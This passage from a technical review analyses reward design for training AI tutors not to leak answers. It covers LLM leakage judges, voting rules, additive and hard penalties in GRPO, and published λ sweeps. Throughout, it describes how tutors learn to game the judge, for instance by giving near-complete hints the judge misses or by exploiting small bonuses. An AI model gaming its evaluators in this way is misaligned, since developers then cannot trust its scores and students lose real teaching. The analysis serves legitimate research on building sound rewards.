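The same model acts as a second judge, with separate instructions about helpfulness. It rejects a dialogue if the tutor writes overly long messages, dominates the conversation, mixes languages, sounds unnatural, or sends incomplete or empty messages. These rules cover the empty turns described in the previous section and discourage lectures. The paper also describes giving full answers as a failure of helpfulness, but the instructions limit this judge to style. The rules therefore favour concise messages, including short leading questions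 such as "What is 7 + 1?"

The program samples two verdicts from each set of instructions, and the dialogue passes only if all four are favorable. The tutor loses the same reward for writing a sentence in Spanish as for stating the answer, so a rejected dialogue may not contain a leak. Logging the leakage and helpfulness verdicts separately would show a developer which is causing the penalty.

### Rules based on what the student has done

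EDUARDO, the training method of Macina and colleagues, applies the narrower rules described earlier about the answer, the key method and the complete path. These rules apply even when the tutor phrases a hint as a question. They also depend on the student's progress, so giving the answer in the sixth message counts as leakage if the student hasn't reached it yet.

The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, receives the problem and the correct answer along with the transcript, so it doesn't have to solve the problem itself. To reject a dialogue, it must quote a tutor message as evidence. A person reviewing the verdict can go straight to that message, and a simple program could confirm that the quotation appears in the transcript. But if a tutor reveals the solution in ten small steps, no single message proves the leak, and the judge may accept the dialogue for lack of a good quotation.

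A separate judge checks factual correctness. Its instructions include a rule against "dictated speech", which means asking the student to repeat what the tutor supplied instead of reasoning independently. This rule targets answer echo, but it also covers a tutor that explains why m² − 2m equals 7 and asks the student to repeat the explanation, even though the final answer never appears.

The factual judge also rejects false statements, uncorrected student errors, incomplete replies and dialogues where the tutor never engages with the problem. These rules should catch the false statements in the calculator-key dialogue. But the factual judge must ignore how strong hints are, so only the leakage judge assesses a near-complete hint that has no errors.

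The tutor's instructions let it demonstrate on a different example only after the student has genuinely tried, but the leakage rules omit that condition. A tutor that opened with a full solution to the problem about r would therefore disobey its instructions but might still pass, unless the judge decided that the demonstration named the key method too early. Adding the condition to the judge's rules would close this gap. A stricter developer could also forbid examples with the same structure, as EduFair-Bench does.

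The table below applies three sets of written rules to invented tutor messages about m. A real judge may not follow its rules this closely.

| Tutor's message | Search for "8" | Whole-dialogue judge of Dinucu-Jianu et al. | EDUARDO's two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is 8," as the first message | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| "The answer is 8," as the sixth message, before the student has found it | Reject | Unclear | Reject |
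| "Since m² − 2m = 7, what is m² − 2m + 1?" before any attempt | Accept | Unclear | Reject |
| "m² − 2m is 7. Can you repeat that?" | Accept | Unclear | Reject |
| "Yes, 8 is right," after the student wrote 8 | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Full solution to the problem about r, after an attempt | Accept | Unclear | Accept |

### Combining several verdicts

A language model may accept a dialogue one time and reject it the next, so both groups collect several verdicts. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues reject a dialogue if any of their four verdicts is negative. Macina and colleagues collect three verdicts from each of their two judges and follow the majority.

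Rejecting a dialogue when any of four verdicts flags a leak produces very different errors from rejecting it when a majority of three do. Suppose each verdict independently catches a leak with probability 0.6 and wrongly flags a clean dialogue with probability 0.05. The any-of-four rule catches a leak with probability 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%, but rejects a clean dialogue with probability 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The majority rule catches a leak with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or about 65%.

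| Voting rule | Leaks caught | Clean dialogues rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 60% | 5% |
| Any of two | 84% | 10% |
| Any of four | 97% | 19% |
| Majority of three | 65% | 0.7% |

In Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' system, only two of the four verdicts concern leakage, so the "any of two" row is closer to the system's chance of catching a leak. The helpfulness verdicts can still add false alarms.

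False alarms matter more as the tutor improves. If 30 of 100 dialogues leak, the any-of-four rule rejects about 29 leaking dialogues and 13 clean ones. If only 10 leak, it rejects about 10 leaking dialogues and 17 clean ones, so most penalties fall on clean dialogues. The majority rule would then reject fewer than one clean dialogue, but it would miss three or four of the ten leaking ones.

Missed leaks are probably a greater danger in training than false alarms. A dialogue with an undetected leak often has the highest solve rate in its group, so GRPO strongly reinforces it. False alarms mostly add noise if they are random, but if they occur mainly when the tutor explains things, training will teach the tutor to explain less.

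The calculation also assumes that the verdicts are independent, which is unlikely when the same model reads the same transcript with the same instructions. If the model doesn't recognise a leading question as a leak, asking it again may not help. Suppose half of all leaks are stated answers, which the judge always catches, and half are leading questions, which it catches with probability 0.2. The average is still 0.6, but any-of-four now catches only 80% of leaks. The majority rule catches 55%, fewer than the 60% a single verdict would catch, because a majority vote makes the judge's usual verdict more likely, and its usual verdict on a leading question is that there was no leak.

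Training then makes the problem worse. The tutor learns to avoid stating answers, which the judge always catches, but has less reason to give up leading questions, which the judge often misses. If only leading questions remain, the any-of-four rule catches 59% of leaks and the majority rule catches 10%.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say they use several judges to avoid overfitting to one judge model, but all four verdicts come from the same model. A judge from another model family would be more likely to have different weaknesses, and an exact-match check could catch a stated answer that both judges miss. Extra judges add computing time, though. At four verdicts per dialogue, a run of about 16,000 dialogues needs about 64,000 verdicts. A typical EDUARDO run has 25,600 dialogues with six verdicts each, or about 154,000 in total.

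### Judging a message, a dialogue or several sessions

A judge can score each tutor message separately to show which message leaked the answer. Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues do this in EduFair-Bench, giving the judge the conversation history so it can check what the student had already said.

If one flagged message is enough to reject a dialogue, false alarms accumulate. With a 5% false-alarm rate per message and ten independent verdicts, a clean dialogue has a 40% chance of rejection. A judge that reads the whole dialogue at once avoids this and can detect a solution that the tutor spreads over many turns, but it may miss one bad message among nine good ones. A developer could combine the two approaches by asking the judge to identify the worst message and, separately, everything the tutor has disclosed by the end.

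Some leaks span more than one dialogue. If a tutor remembers earlier sessions, it could solve the problem about r on Monday and tutor the problem about m on Tuesday. A judge that reads only Tuesday's transcript would miss the leak. It could also wrongly reject the tutor for reminding the student of a result the student had derived on Monday. Dinucu-Jianu et al. and Macina et al. train on separate single-problem dialogues, so neither group's judge has to account for earlier sessions.

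Even a judge given the right text may not follow its instructions. In the EduFair-Bench example about a supercritical fluid, the judge credited a question that the tutor itself had answered, although the instructions for scoring scaffolding explicitly exclude such questions. Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues think the judge responded to the form of the question instead of checking what work remained for the student.

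The judge did mark the same message as leakage. Its leakage instructions require it to choose leakage when in doubt, but its scaffolding instructions have no such default. The researchers link the judge's leniency to this difference. An explicit default may therefore help, and so may keeping the leakage verdict separate from any engagement score.

The same conversation contains a less obvious departure from the instructions. Read literally, the leakage rule exempts only questions with no subject content. Earlier in the dialogue, the tutor asked what happens to the boundary between liquid and gas as temperature and pressure rise. This question has subject content, but both the judge and the human annotators accepted it. The verdict was sensible, but a developer who had read only the instructions would have expected the judge to reject the question.

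### Checking the judge against people

Finding out what a judge catches requires comparing its labels with those people gave the same dialogues. For leakage, the EduFair-Bench judge agreed with the human consensus at 0.87 on 180 tutor messages, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The three annotators reached 0.93 among themselves before discussing their labels. The judge's agreement is good, but the messages came from only 18 conversations, and the annotators seem to have refined their rules on those same conversations, which would inflate the result. Neither Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues nor Macina and colleagues report a comparable figure for their training judges.

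Language models that judge whole dialogues can agree closely with people on related questions. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), GPT-5-mini judged whether a mathematics student had overcome a misconception and differed from the human consensus on only 3 of 100 dialogues. In two of these, it gave the student too much credit. One student had applied the formula for integration by parts correctly, but the annotators thought the original error, a poor choice of strategy, remained. A leakage judge could make a similar mistake by accepting a correct calculation as evidence that the student had found the method.

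Another option is to train a small model on human preferences. Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) trained one with 0.5 billion parameters in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*. Given two tutor replies to a student's mistake, the model chose the same one as people did 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It outperformed larger general-purpose reward models and would take little compute to run. But its score combines several qualities, including clarity and whether the reply locates the mistake, so a low score doesn't show that the tutor leaked the answer.

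The labelled set should contain enough examples of both leaks and clean dialogues. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) describes a check for its fallacy tutor with 15 positive and 15 negative dialogues for each quality judged. This balance is useful because a small random sample would contain hardly any rare failures. But 15 of each is still few. A judge that catches all 15 leaks could plausibly miss almost one in five leaks in general, and a judge with a 5% false-alarm rate would make no mistakes on 15 clean dialogues nearly half the time.

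When testing a training judge, the types of leak in the test set matter as much as the number of examples. A judge that misses every leading question would still score well on a set made up mostly of stated answers. The set should therefore include near-complete hints, answer echoes, solutions spread over several turns and worked analogous problems, with a separate detection rate for each. It also needs dialogues from later in training, because by then the tutor may be leaking in ways that the untrained model rarely did.

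## Setting the strength of the penalty

The developer has to decide how much reward to subtract when a judge rejects a dialogue. If the penalty is too small, a tutor that states the answer still gets more reward than one that guides the student. A larger penalty can change that, but only for leaks the judge detects, and it may also teach the tutor to withhold help that students need.

### Two penalty formulas

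Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues use this reward:

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) · λ

- r is the reward for the whole dialogue.
- r_sol is the student's solve rate after the dialogue, between 0 and 1.
- r_ped is 1 if every judge verdict accepts the dialogue and 0 if any verdict rejects it.
- λ is the penalty weight, a number of zero or more that the developer chooses.

The reward equals the solve rate if the judges accept the dialogue, and the solve rate minus λ if they reject it. With λ = 0.75, a dialogue after which the student gets six of eight attempts right earns 0.75 if accepted and 0 if rejected.

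They also tried a version they call "hard", in which a rejected dialogue earns −λ whatever the student achieved:

r = r_sol if r_ped = 1, and r = −λ if r_ped = 0

Under the additive formula, student success can offset the penalty. At λ = 0.75, a rejected dialogue with eight correct attempts receives a reward of 0.25, while one with two receives −0.5. Under the hard formula both receive −0.75, so if the judge rejects a dialogue for leaking, the tutor gains nothing from any correct attempts the leak produced.

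The training program also adds a few rewards for form, such as the bonus for ending a conversation early and a deduction of 0.5 when a message exceeds the length limit. The examples below omit these.

### Which behaviour earns the most

Suppose a tutor can guide the student, give a near-complete hint or state the answer. The numbers in this example are invented. Guiding gives a solve rate of 0.50, and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of guided dialogues. Hinting gives 0.75, with 25% rejected. Stating the answer gives 0.95, with 95% rejected.

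Under the additive formula, the average reward is the solve rate minus λ times the rejection probability. Under the hard formula, the solve rate counts only in accepted dialogues, so rejections also reduce that term. The table assumes that students do equally well in accepted and rejected dialogues of the same kind.

| Tutor's approach | Solve rate | Rejection probability | Average reward, additive | Average reward, hard |
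|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 − 0.05λ | 0.475 − 0.05λ |
| Near-complete hint | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 − 0.25λ | 0.5625 − 0.25λ |
| Stating the answer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 − 0.95λ | 0.0475 − 0.95λ |

With no penalty, stating the answer earns the most under the additive formula. Hinting earns more than stating the answer when 0.75 − 0.25λ exceeds 0.95 − 0.95λ, which happens when λ is above 0.20/0.70, or about 0.29. Guiding earns more than hinting only when λ is above 0.25/0.20 = 1.25. Between those two values, the penalty teaches the tutor to give near-complete hints instead of stating answers, and a developer who checks only for stated answers would miss the remaining leakage.

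Under the hard formula, hinting scores higher than stating the answer even at λ = 0, so the first switch does not occur. Guiding overtakes hinting at λ = 0.0875/0.20, or about 0.44. The hard formula needs a much smaller λ to make guiding the best choice because a rejected hint loses the reward for the student's success as well as λ.

These are average rewards. GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards within each group, which could move the exact switching points. A short training run may stop before the tutor reaches the behaviour with the highest average reward.

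### A stronger penalty cannot repair a blind spot

A judge that is worse at recognising near-complete hints might reject only 5% of them, the same share as for guided dialogues. Under the additive formula, hinting would then earn 0.75 − 0.05λ and guiding 0.50 − 0.05λ, a gap of 0.25 at every λ. Under the hard formula, the gap is about 0.24 at every λ. Raising λ lowers both rewards equally, so it can't change which behaviour earns more.

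In general, guiding overtakes hinting under the additive formula at

λ = (hint's solve rate − guiding's solve rate) / (hint's rejection probability − guiding's rejection probability)

The denominator measures how well the judge tells the two apart. As it approaches zero, the required λ grows without limit.

| Share of hints the judge rejects | λ needed, additive | λ needed, hard |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.56 | Any, including 0 |
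| 25% | 1.25 | 0.44 |
| 15% | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 5 | 4 |
| 5% | No value works | No value works |

If the judge rejected fewer hints than guided dialogues, a higher λ would make things worse. This could happen with a judge that tends to reject long explanations, because leading questions are usually short.

False alarms also raise the required λ. If the judge still rejected 25% of hints but also rejected 15% of guided dialogues, λ would have to be 2.5 instead of 1.25 in the additive formula. Wrongly rejecting ten more guided dialogues per hundred raises the required λ as much as missing ten more hints per hundred.

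The required λ also depends on the voting rule, so a value that works with one rule may be far too small with another. Suppose each verdict independently has a 25% chance of rejecting a hint and a 5% chance of rejecting a guided dialogue. If any one of four verdicts is enough to reject, those chances rise to about 68% and 19%, and guiding earns more reward than hinting from λ = 0.5. If rejection takes a majority of three verdicts, the chances fall to about 16% and 1%, and guiding earns more only from about λ = 1.7.

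A developer can estimate these numbers before an expensive training run by generating dialogues with the untrained tutor, having people sort them into guiding, hinting and telling, and using the training program to get the solve rate and rejection rate for each kind. If the judge rejects hints about as often as guidance, fixing the judge makes more sense than adjusting λ. The developer needs to repeat the estimate during training, because the tutor may learn to give hints that the judge rejects less often than those in the first sample.

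### When the judge rejects every dialogue

In GRPO, the penalty affects the tutor's training only if the judge accepts some of the dialogues in a group and rejects others. The calculation so far assumes that it always has an effect. The analysis below follows from the formulas, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues do not report it.

Suppose the judge rejects all eight dialogues on a problem. Under the additive formula, each reward is the solve rate minus λ. The group's average reward is then the average solve rate minus λ, and subtracting the average cancels λ:

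(r_sol − λ) − (average r_sol − λ) = r_sol − average r_sol

Subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change their standard deviation either, so the advantages are the same as they would be with no penalty. The table uses the solve rates of the group in the first section, but here the tutor leaked in all eight dialogues and λ is 0.75.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Reward, additive | Advantage, additive | Reward, hard | Advantage, hard |
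|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (two dialogues) | 0.250 | +1.5 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.000 | +0.5 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.125 | 0.0 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 4 (two dialogues) | −0.250 | −0.5 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.375 | −1.0 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.500 | −1.5 | −0.75 | 0 |

The two dialogues where the tutor leaked most effectively get the highest advantage, so training makes them more likely. A larger λ would not help. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the advantages in a group always sum to zero. Unless all eight dialogues get equal rewards, GRPO therefore has to make some of them more likely.

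With the hard formula, all eight rewards are −0.75 and every advantage is zero, so the tutor learns nothing from the group. That is better than learning to leak more effectively. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same loss of signal when a model fails every attempt at a hard problem, and warns that loss curves and accuracy can look stable meanwhile. Only a separate term that keeps the model close to its starting point still affects training, as *ExTra* (2026) shows. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues give that term a weight of just 0.001.

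Even the hard formula is safe only if nothing else in the reward varies between the rejected dialogues. Suppose a program adds the 0.1 bonus for ending early after applying the hard penalty, and one of eight rejected dialogues earns it. The average reward rises by 0.0125, the standard deviation is about 0.033, and the dialogue that ended early gets an advantage of about +2.6. Normalisation makes this small bonus the whole training signal for that problem. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this kind of amplification in language-model agents that received a small extra reward at each step. The amplified size of the extra reward showed no trend as its weight was varied over a tenfold range, and training collapsed at every setting.

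How often a whole group is rejected depends on how the tutor behaves when training starts. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B leaks in 29.3% of dialogues. If those leaks were independent, fewer than one group in 10,000 would consist entirely of leaks. The true share of rejected groups is likely higher, because some problems probably invite leaks much more than others and the helpfulness judge rejects dialogues too. For the tutor trained without a penalty, which leaks in 89.5% of dialogues, the same calculation gives about 41% of groups with leaks in all eight dialogues. Applying the penalty from the start is therefore better than adding it later to a tutor that leaks habitually.

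### What a very large λ does

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues expect that as λ approaches infinity, "only pedagogy matters". This holds when the judge accepts some dialogues in a group and rejects others, but not when it rejects all of them, because λ then cancels out.

Under the additive formula, setting λ above 1 ensures that every accepted dialogue in a mixed group earns more than every rejected one, even if the student failed all eight attempts after the accepted dialogue. This is because the solve rate lies between 0 and 1, so an accepted dialogue earns at least 0 and a rejected one at most 1 − λ. Below λ = 1, a dialogue that leaks the answer can still earn more than an accepted one. At λ = 0.75, for example, a rejected dialogue with eight correct attempts earns 0.25, while an accepted dialogue with one correct attempt earns 0.125.

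At the same λ, an accepted dialogue with two correct attempts also earns 0.25, so GRPO treats it the same as the successful leak. *GDPO* (2026) criticises this loss of information in any training that sums several rewards before normalising them.

Raising λ well above 1 weakens the signal about student success, although it doesn't change which dialogues rank higher. Suppose the judge rejects four dialogues in which the tutor states the answer and accepts four in which it guides the student, with solve rates of 0.75, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25 in the accepted ones. At λ = 1.5, the best guided dialogue gets an advantage of about +1.5 and the worst about +0.5. At λ = 10, they get +1.05 and +0.95, so training rewards passing the judge and barely distinguishes good guidance from poor.

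The penalty also disappears when the judge accepts all eight dialogues. If it rejects 5% of dialogues at random, it will accept all eight in about two-thirds of groups. The solve rate alone then determines the advantages, and near-complete hints that the judge missed will often get the highest ones. As the tutor learns to avoid rejection, λ affects fewer of its updates, and the kinds of leak the judge misses matter more.

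### The published sweep

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained tutors with six values of λ under the additive formula, along with a few variants. The table gives each tutor's solve-rate gain in percentage points, leakage rate and teaching-quality score (higher is better).

| Training reward | Gain | Leakage | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained tutor) | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| Additive, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
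| Additive, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| Additive, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| Additive, λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| Additive, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| Additive, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| Additive, λ = 1.5, with thinking | 17.0 | 7.4% | 4.9 |
| Hard, λ = 1.0 | 12.6 | 5.3% | 4.2 |
| Hard, λ = 1.0, with thinking | 20.5 | 6.9% | 4.3 |
| Hard, λ = 1.0, without r_sol | 7.6 | 3.4% | 3.9 |

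The first increase in λ removed far more leakage per point of gain lost than the second. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 cut leakage by 64.4 points and gain by 5.3, a ratio of about 12 to 1. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 cut leakage by another 19.7 points and gain by another 9.7, a ratio of about 2 to 1.

This resembles the invented example, where a small penalty stops the tutor from stating answers but only a much larger one stops the hints. Tutors trained with a low penalty often used answer fragments, which also suggests this pattern. Confirming the switch from stating to hinting would require a breakdown of the kinds of leak at each λ, which nobody has published.

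Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues conclude that a higher λ reduces leakage and improves teaching quality but lowers student success. This holds when comparing the lowest and highest values they tested, but not at every step between them. Leakage rises from 10.6% at λ = 0.75 to 18.4% at 1.0, falls slightly to 15.1% at 1.25, and then drops to 5.4% at 1.5. Gain also rises between 1.0 and 1.25, although the trade-off implies it should fall.

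They describe their tutors as lying on a Pareto frontier, the set of options for which no alternative is better on one measure without being worse on the other. The tutor trained at λ = 1.0 is not on it, because the one trained at 0.75 has both a higher gain and lower leakage. The other additive runs do form a trade-off curve, but their order along it doesn't match the order of their λ values. The tutor trained at 1.25 has more leakage and a higher gain than the one trained at 0.75. On these figures, a developer who raised λ from 0.75 to 1.0 to bring leakage slightly below 10.6% would have got a tutor that was worse on every measure in the table.

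### One run per setting

The bump is most likely due to chance differences between training runs. The paper gives one result for each setting and mentions no repeated runs, random seeds or error bars. According to the paper, simulated dialogues also introduce variance and can make training unstable. Each run lasted only about 300 updates, so some tutors' behaviour may still have been changing when training ended.

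Sampling error in the test is probably too small to explain the bump. With 500 test dialogues, a leakage rate near 15% would vary by about 3 points either way, but 10.6% and 18.4% differ by nearly 8. The difference between 18.4% and 15.1% could easily be noise.

Other explanations are possible. The penalty is based on verdicts from the training judge, Qwen2.5-14B, while the table shows verdicts from Gemma3-27B, so a tutor could give hints that pass the first judge but fail the second. The penalty also covers helpfulness verdicts, so a tutor can lower its rejection rate by writing shorter or more natural messages without reducing leakage. Publishing the training judge's rejection rates for each run, with leakage and helpfulness reported separately, would help test both explanations.

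The variants with thinking, in which the tutor plans each message in hidden text before writing it, also suggest that results differ widely between runs. Thinking raised the gain by 7.9 points under the hard formula and lowered it by 4.2 points under the additive formula at λ = 1.5. Thinking might have opposite effects under the two formulas, but with one run of each, chance is an equally reasonable explanation.

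At about $400 a run, the six additive settings cost about $2,400. Running each setting three times would cost about $7,200. A developer who can't afford that would learn more from three runs at each of two settings than from one run at each of six. Until someone repeats the sweep, its results support the claim that some penalty is much better than none, but they aren't enough to choose between 0.75 and 1.25.

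Scores rose more steadily with λ on a second test, MathTutorBench, though it covers only three values. This set of tutoring tasks gives the tutor part of an existing conversation and compares its next message with a human teacher's. On the main task for guiding a student, the untrained tutor's message beat the human teacher's 37% of the time, compared with 39%, 48% and 57% for tutors trained at λ = 0, 0.75 and 1.25. The comparison uses the same scoring model as the teaching score in the table, so it is not fully independent evidence. It also judges only a single message, so it is weak evidence of how much a tutor gives away over a whole dialogue.

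### The hard penalty in practice

At λ = 1.0, the tutor trained with the hard formula had 5.3% leakage, compared with 18.4% for the additive formula, and about half the gain. In the invented example, the best choice at λ = 1.0 is guiding under the hard formula and hinting under the additive one, so the formulas predict the direction of both differences.

However, the additive run at λ = 1.5 leaked almost exactly as little, 5.4%, and had a gain of 21.2 points instead of 12.6, so the hard formula doesn't look like the better choice. This may be because the hard formula discards more information. When the judge wrongly rejects a good guided dialogue, the tutor gets no credit for the student's success, and it learns nothing from a group with eight rejections. With thinking, the hard version reached a gain of 20.5 points at 6.9% leakage, close to the additive run. Each of these figures comes from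 one run.

The variant without r_sol rewarded the tutor only for passing the judges. It had the lowest leakage, 3.4%, but its gain of 7.6 points was below the untrained tutor's 11.3. Its teaching score was 3.9, the same as the tutor trained at λ = 0.75, whose gain was more than three times as high. A developer who watched only leakage and the teaching score could miss that the tutor had become much less useful to the student.

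### Reusing a published value

Later work has borrowed these settings. In *Rewarding How Models Think Pedagogically* (Lee, Bae and colleagues, 2026), the reward keeps the additive penalty at λ = 0.75 and adds a smaller term for the quality of the tutor's hidden reasoning:

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) · 0.75 + (r_think − 0.6) · 0.3

Here r_think is a language model's score for the reasoning, from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.6 lowers the reward. Lee and colleagues' best tutor, which started from an 8B reasoning model, had a gain of 29.4 points and a leakage rate of 17.2%. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues got 25.3 points and 10.6% with the same λ. These figures can't be used to rank the tutors, because the starting model, the judge and the unit of measurement all differ (Lee and colleagues define leakage as a share of tutor responses). They do show that the effect of λ = 0.75 depends on the judge and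 the tutor it was tuned with.

Wei and colleagues took the λ = 1.25 run as their baseline. Their tutor had a gain of 30.2 points and 12.9% leakage, compared with 29.1 points and 15.1% for the baseline. Leakage was therefore 2.2 percentage points lower, or 14.6% of the baseline's rate, which they misreport as 14.6 percentage points. The 2.2-point reduction is smaller than the unexplained differences between neighbouring values of λ in the sweep. The runs at λ = 0.75 and 1.5 both had less leakage than their tutor, but also lower gains.

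### Does LearnLM penalise leakage too much?

LearnLM 2.0 had the highest teaching score in the comparison, 6.8. It leaked answers in 0.9% of dialogues and gained only 4.3 points. An earlier version, LearnLM 1.5 Pro, leaked in 2.6% and gained 1.5 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suspect that being this strict about leakage holds students back, and Wei and colleagues interpret the figures the same way.

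One reply is that the gain partly measures copying, so a tutor that withholds answers loses points that have nothing to do with learning. Macina and colleagues object that the solve rate and the penalty therefore push the tutor toward opposite behaviors, and that how well it teaches depends on how the developer balances them. Wei and colleagues criticize earlier rewards because a correct answer may only repeat what the teacher said. This criticism applies equally to the gain they cite against LearnLM.

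One dialogue can raise the solve rate by at most 100 points. The tutor trained at λ = 1.5 leaked in 5.4% of dialogues, so those dialogues contributed at most 5.4 points to its average gain of 21.2. At least 15.8 points came from dialogues in which the test judge found no leak, which is much more than LearnLM's entire gain. The untrained tutor leaked in 29.3% of dialogues, enough to account for its whole gain of 11.3 points, so its lead over LearnLM is not evidence that it teaches better.

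Those 15.8 points could come from better teaching or from near-complete hints that the judge accepted. The figures don't show which, but the second possibility is serious because Macina and colleagues found far more leakage in a released tutor from this project when they applied a stricter judge.

LearnLM also faced a disadvantage unrelated to leakage. Unlike LearnLM, the trained tutors had practised on thousands of dialogues with the same student model and the same 16-turn limit. A patient tutor may run out of turns before a weak student reaches the answer. The explanation that LearnLM's training penalised leakage too strongly is a guess based on its behaviour, since the comparison did not include a version of LearnLM trained differently.

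A tutor can have low leakage and still produce a large gain. Lee and colleagues also prompted general models to tutor, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had gains of 29 and 34 points under two different prompts with no detected leaks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro leaked in about 40% of cases and gained only 1 and 8 points. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model that may miss subtle hints, and it rated only about half of GPT-5.2's replies as helpful. Still, if those results hold up, LearnLM's low gain comes from LearnLM itself or its fit with this student, and isn't an inevitable result of avoiding leaks.

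Even when the tutor leaks nothing, a student's gain on the tutored problem can overstate what it could do on another. Macina and colleagues measured gains on both kinds of problem for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which leaked in 5% of dialogues, and hid the tutor's messages during the test. The student achieved 41% of the possible improvement on the tutored problem but only 21% on a new variant, probably in part because it could reuse its own working on the tutored one. They did not test LearnLM, so nobody has yet shown whether its students do as poorly on new problems as on the tutored ones.

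## Other ways of writing leakage into the reward

The additive penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the student's solve rate when a judge rejects a dialogue. Other researchers have tried a graded penalty for giveaway words, a leakage score combined with seven other scores, a reward for giving the right amount of help, and a reward for the tutor's private reasoning. Their results are hard to compare because the rest of the reward differs too. A leakage term matters most when giving away the answer would raise the other terms.

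### A keyword penalty in science tutoring

Wang and colleagues score each tutor reply in HeuristicEdu, their method for training science tutors, with this reward:

R = α · R_cog + β · R_eng − γ · R_dir

- R_cog compares the tutor's reply with the child's question on Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level scale of mental demand that runs from remembering to creating. It is the reply's level minus the question's level, divided by 5.
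- R_eng is a score from 0 to 1 for features that tended to go with follow-up questions from children on a real platform, such as analogies and rhetorical questions.
- R_dir is the directness score described earlier, the share of listed science terms that the tutor introduces.

None of these terms measures whether the child works out the answer. A tutor that states the answer gets no reward if the child later succeeds, and probably gets a lower R_cog, because a plain fact requires little thinking from the child.

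The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 797 tutoring dialogues. They then trained it with GRPO, once with γ = 0.2 and once with γ = 0, keeping α and β at 0.4. For the test, each tutor discussed 30 new questions with a simulated child for up to four rounds. A dialogue succeeded if the child stated the concept and the tutor never used a listed term.

| Tutor | Successful dialogues | Leaking dialogues |
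|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 9 (30.0%) | 9 (30.0%) |
| Fine-tuned on dialogues | 15 (50.0%) | 8 (26.7%) |
| GRPO with the keyword penalty | 13 (43.3%) | 7 (23.3%) |
| GRPO without the keyword penalty | 19 (63.3%) | 4 (13.3%) |

The tutor trained without the penalty had a higher success rate and leaked less. Wang and colleagues think the penalty suppresses scientific vocabulary in general, including precise words that the tutor could use as cues. They add that R_eng rewards rich language, so it and the penalty partly cancel out. This could explain the penalized tutor's lower success rate, but not its leakage. The test counts a leak when the tutor uses a listed term, so a tutor that had learned to avoid scientific words should have leaked less.

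Chance is a simpler explanation. If both tutors leaked at about 18%, a gap of three or more dialogues, like the one observed, would appear in roughly 40% of such tests. The six-dialogue gap in success is less likely to be chance, but equally good tutors would still differ by that much about 15% of the time. These estimates ignore variation between training runs, and each version was trained only once.

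A search over other weights suggests that this variation is large. The researchers tried nine combinations, rating each by its success rate minus half its leakage rate. Every combination with γ of at least 0.2 and β of at most 0.4 scored below zero, yet the main run with the penalty used γ = 0.2 and β = 0.4 and scored 0.317. Either small changes in the weights have very large effects, or single runs are unreliable.

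The penalty was also small. If a question has four listed terms, naming one lowers the tutor's reward by 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.05. A reply that the judge places one level higher on Bloom's taxonomy raises it by 0.4 × 1/5 = 0.08. A tutor could therefore name "photosynthesis" in a slightly more demanding question and still get a higher total reward.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a ban on certain words works better as an instruction than as a training penalty. Their evidence is that Qwen-plus, a larger model told to avoid the listed terms, leaked in only 2 of 30 dialogues and succeeded in 12. But this comparison changes both the model and the method, so it can't show that the training penalty was at fault.

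### One score among eight

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with eight scores for the whole dialogue. A reward model rates the tutor on accuracy, leakage control, completeness, cognitive load, Socratic guidance, metacognition (getting students to reflect on their own reasoning), adaptivity and emotional support. If the tutor leaves the problem unfinished, all eight scores drop to zero.

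The leakage score has two categories: full leakage, where the tutor gives the answer or the decisive derivation too early, and partial leakage, where its hints leave the student with only checking to do. Under this score, the tutor may explain directly if the student has tried enough, stays stuck or asks for an explanation. The exception for requests could matter in training, because the simulated student asks for help or clarification in about 11% of its turns.

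If eight scores are averaged and the result is given to GRPO, a score that varies widely between dialogues has more influence than one that varies little. The invented group below has four dialogues and only two scores. Leakage control ranges from 0.5 to 0.7, and guidance from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Dialogue | Leakage control | Guidance | Advantage from the averaged score | Advantage when normalised separately |
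|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks less, guides badly | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.73 | 0 |
| Leaks less, guides well | 0.7 | 0.9 | +1.21 | +1 |
| Leaks more, guides badly | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.21 | −1 |
| Leaks more, guides well | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.73 | 0 |

If the scores are averaged first, training reinforces the dialogue that leaks more but has good guidance. Chang and colleagues instead compute a separate advantage for each score and then average the advantages. Differences in leakage then count as much as differences in guidance, so training does not reinforce the leakier dialogue.

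They tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, adding one component at a time. The scores in the table are ratings out of 100 (higher is better), so a leakage-control score of 84.7 doesn't mean that 15.3% of dialogues leaked.

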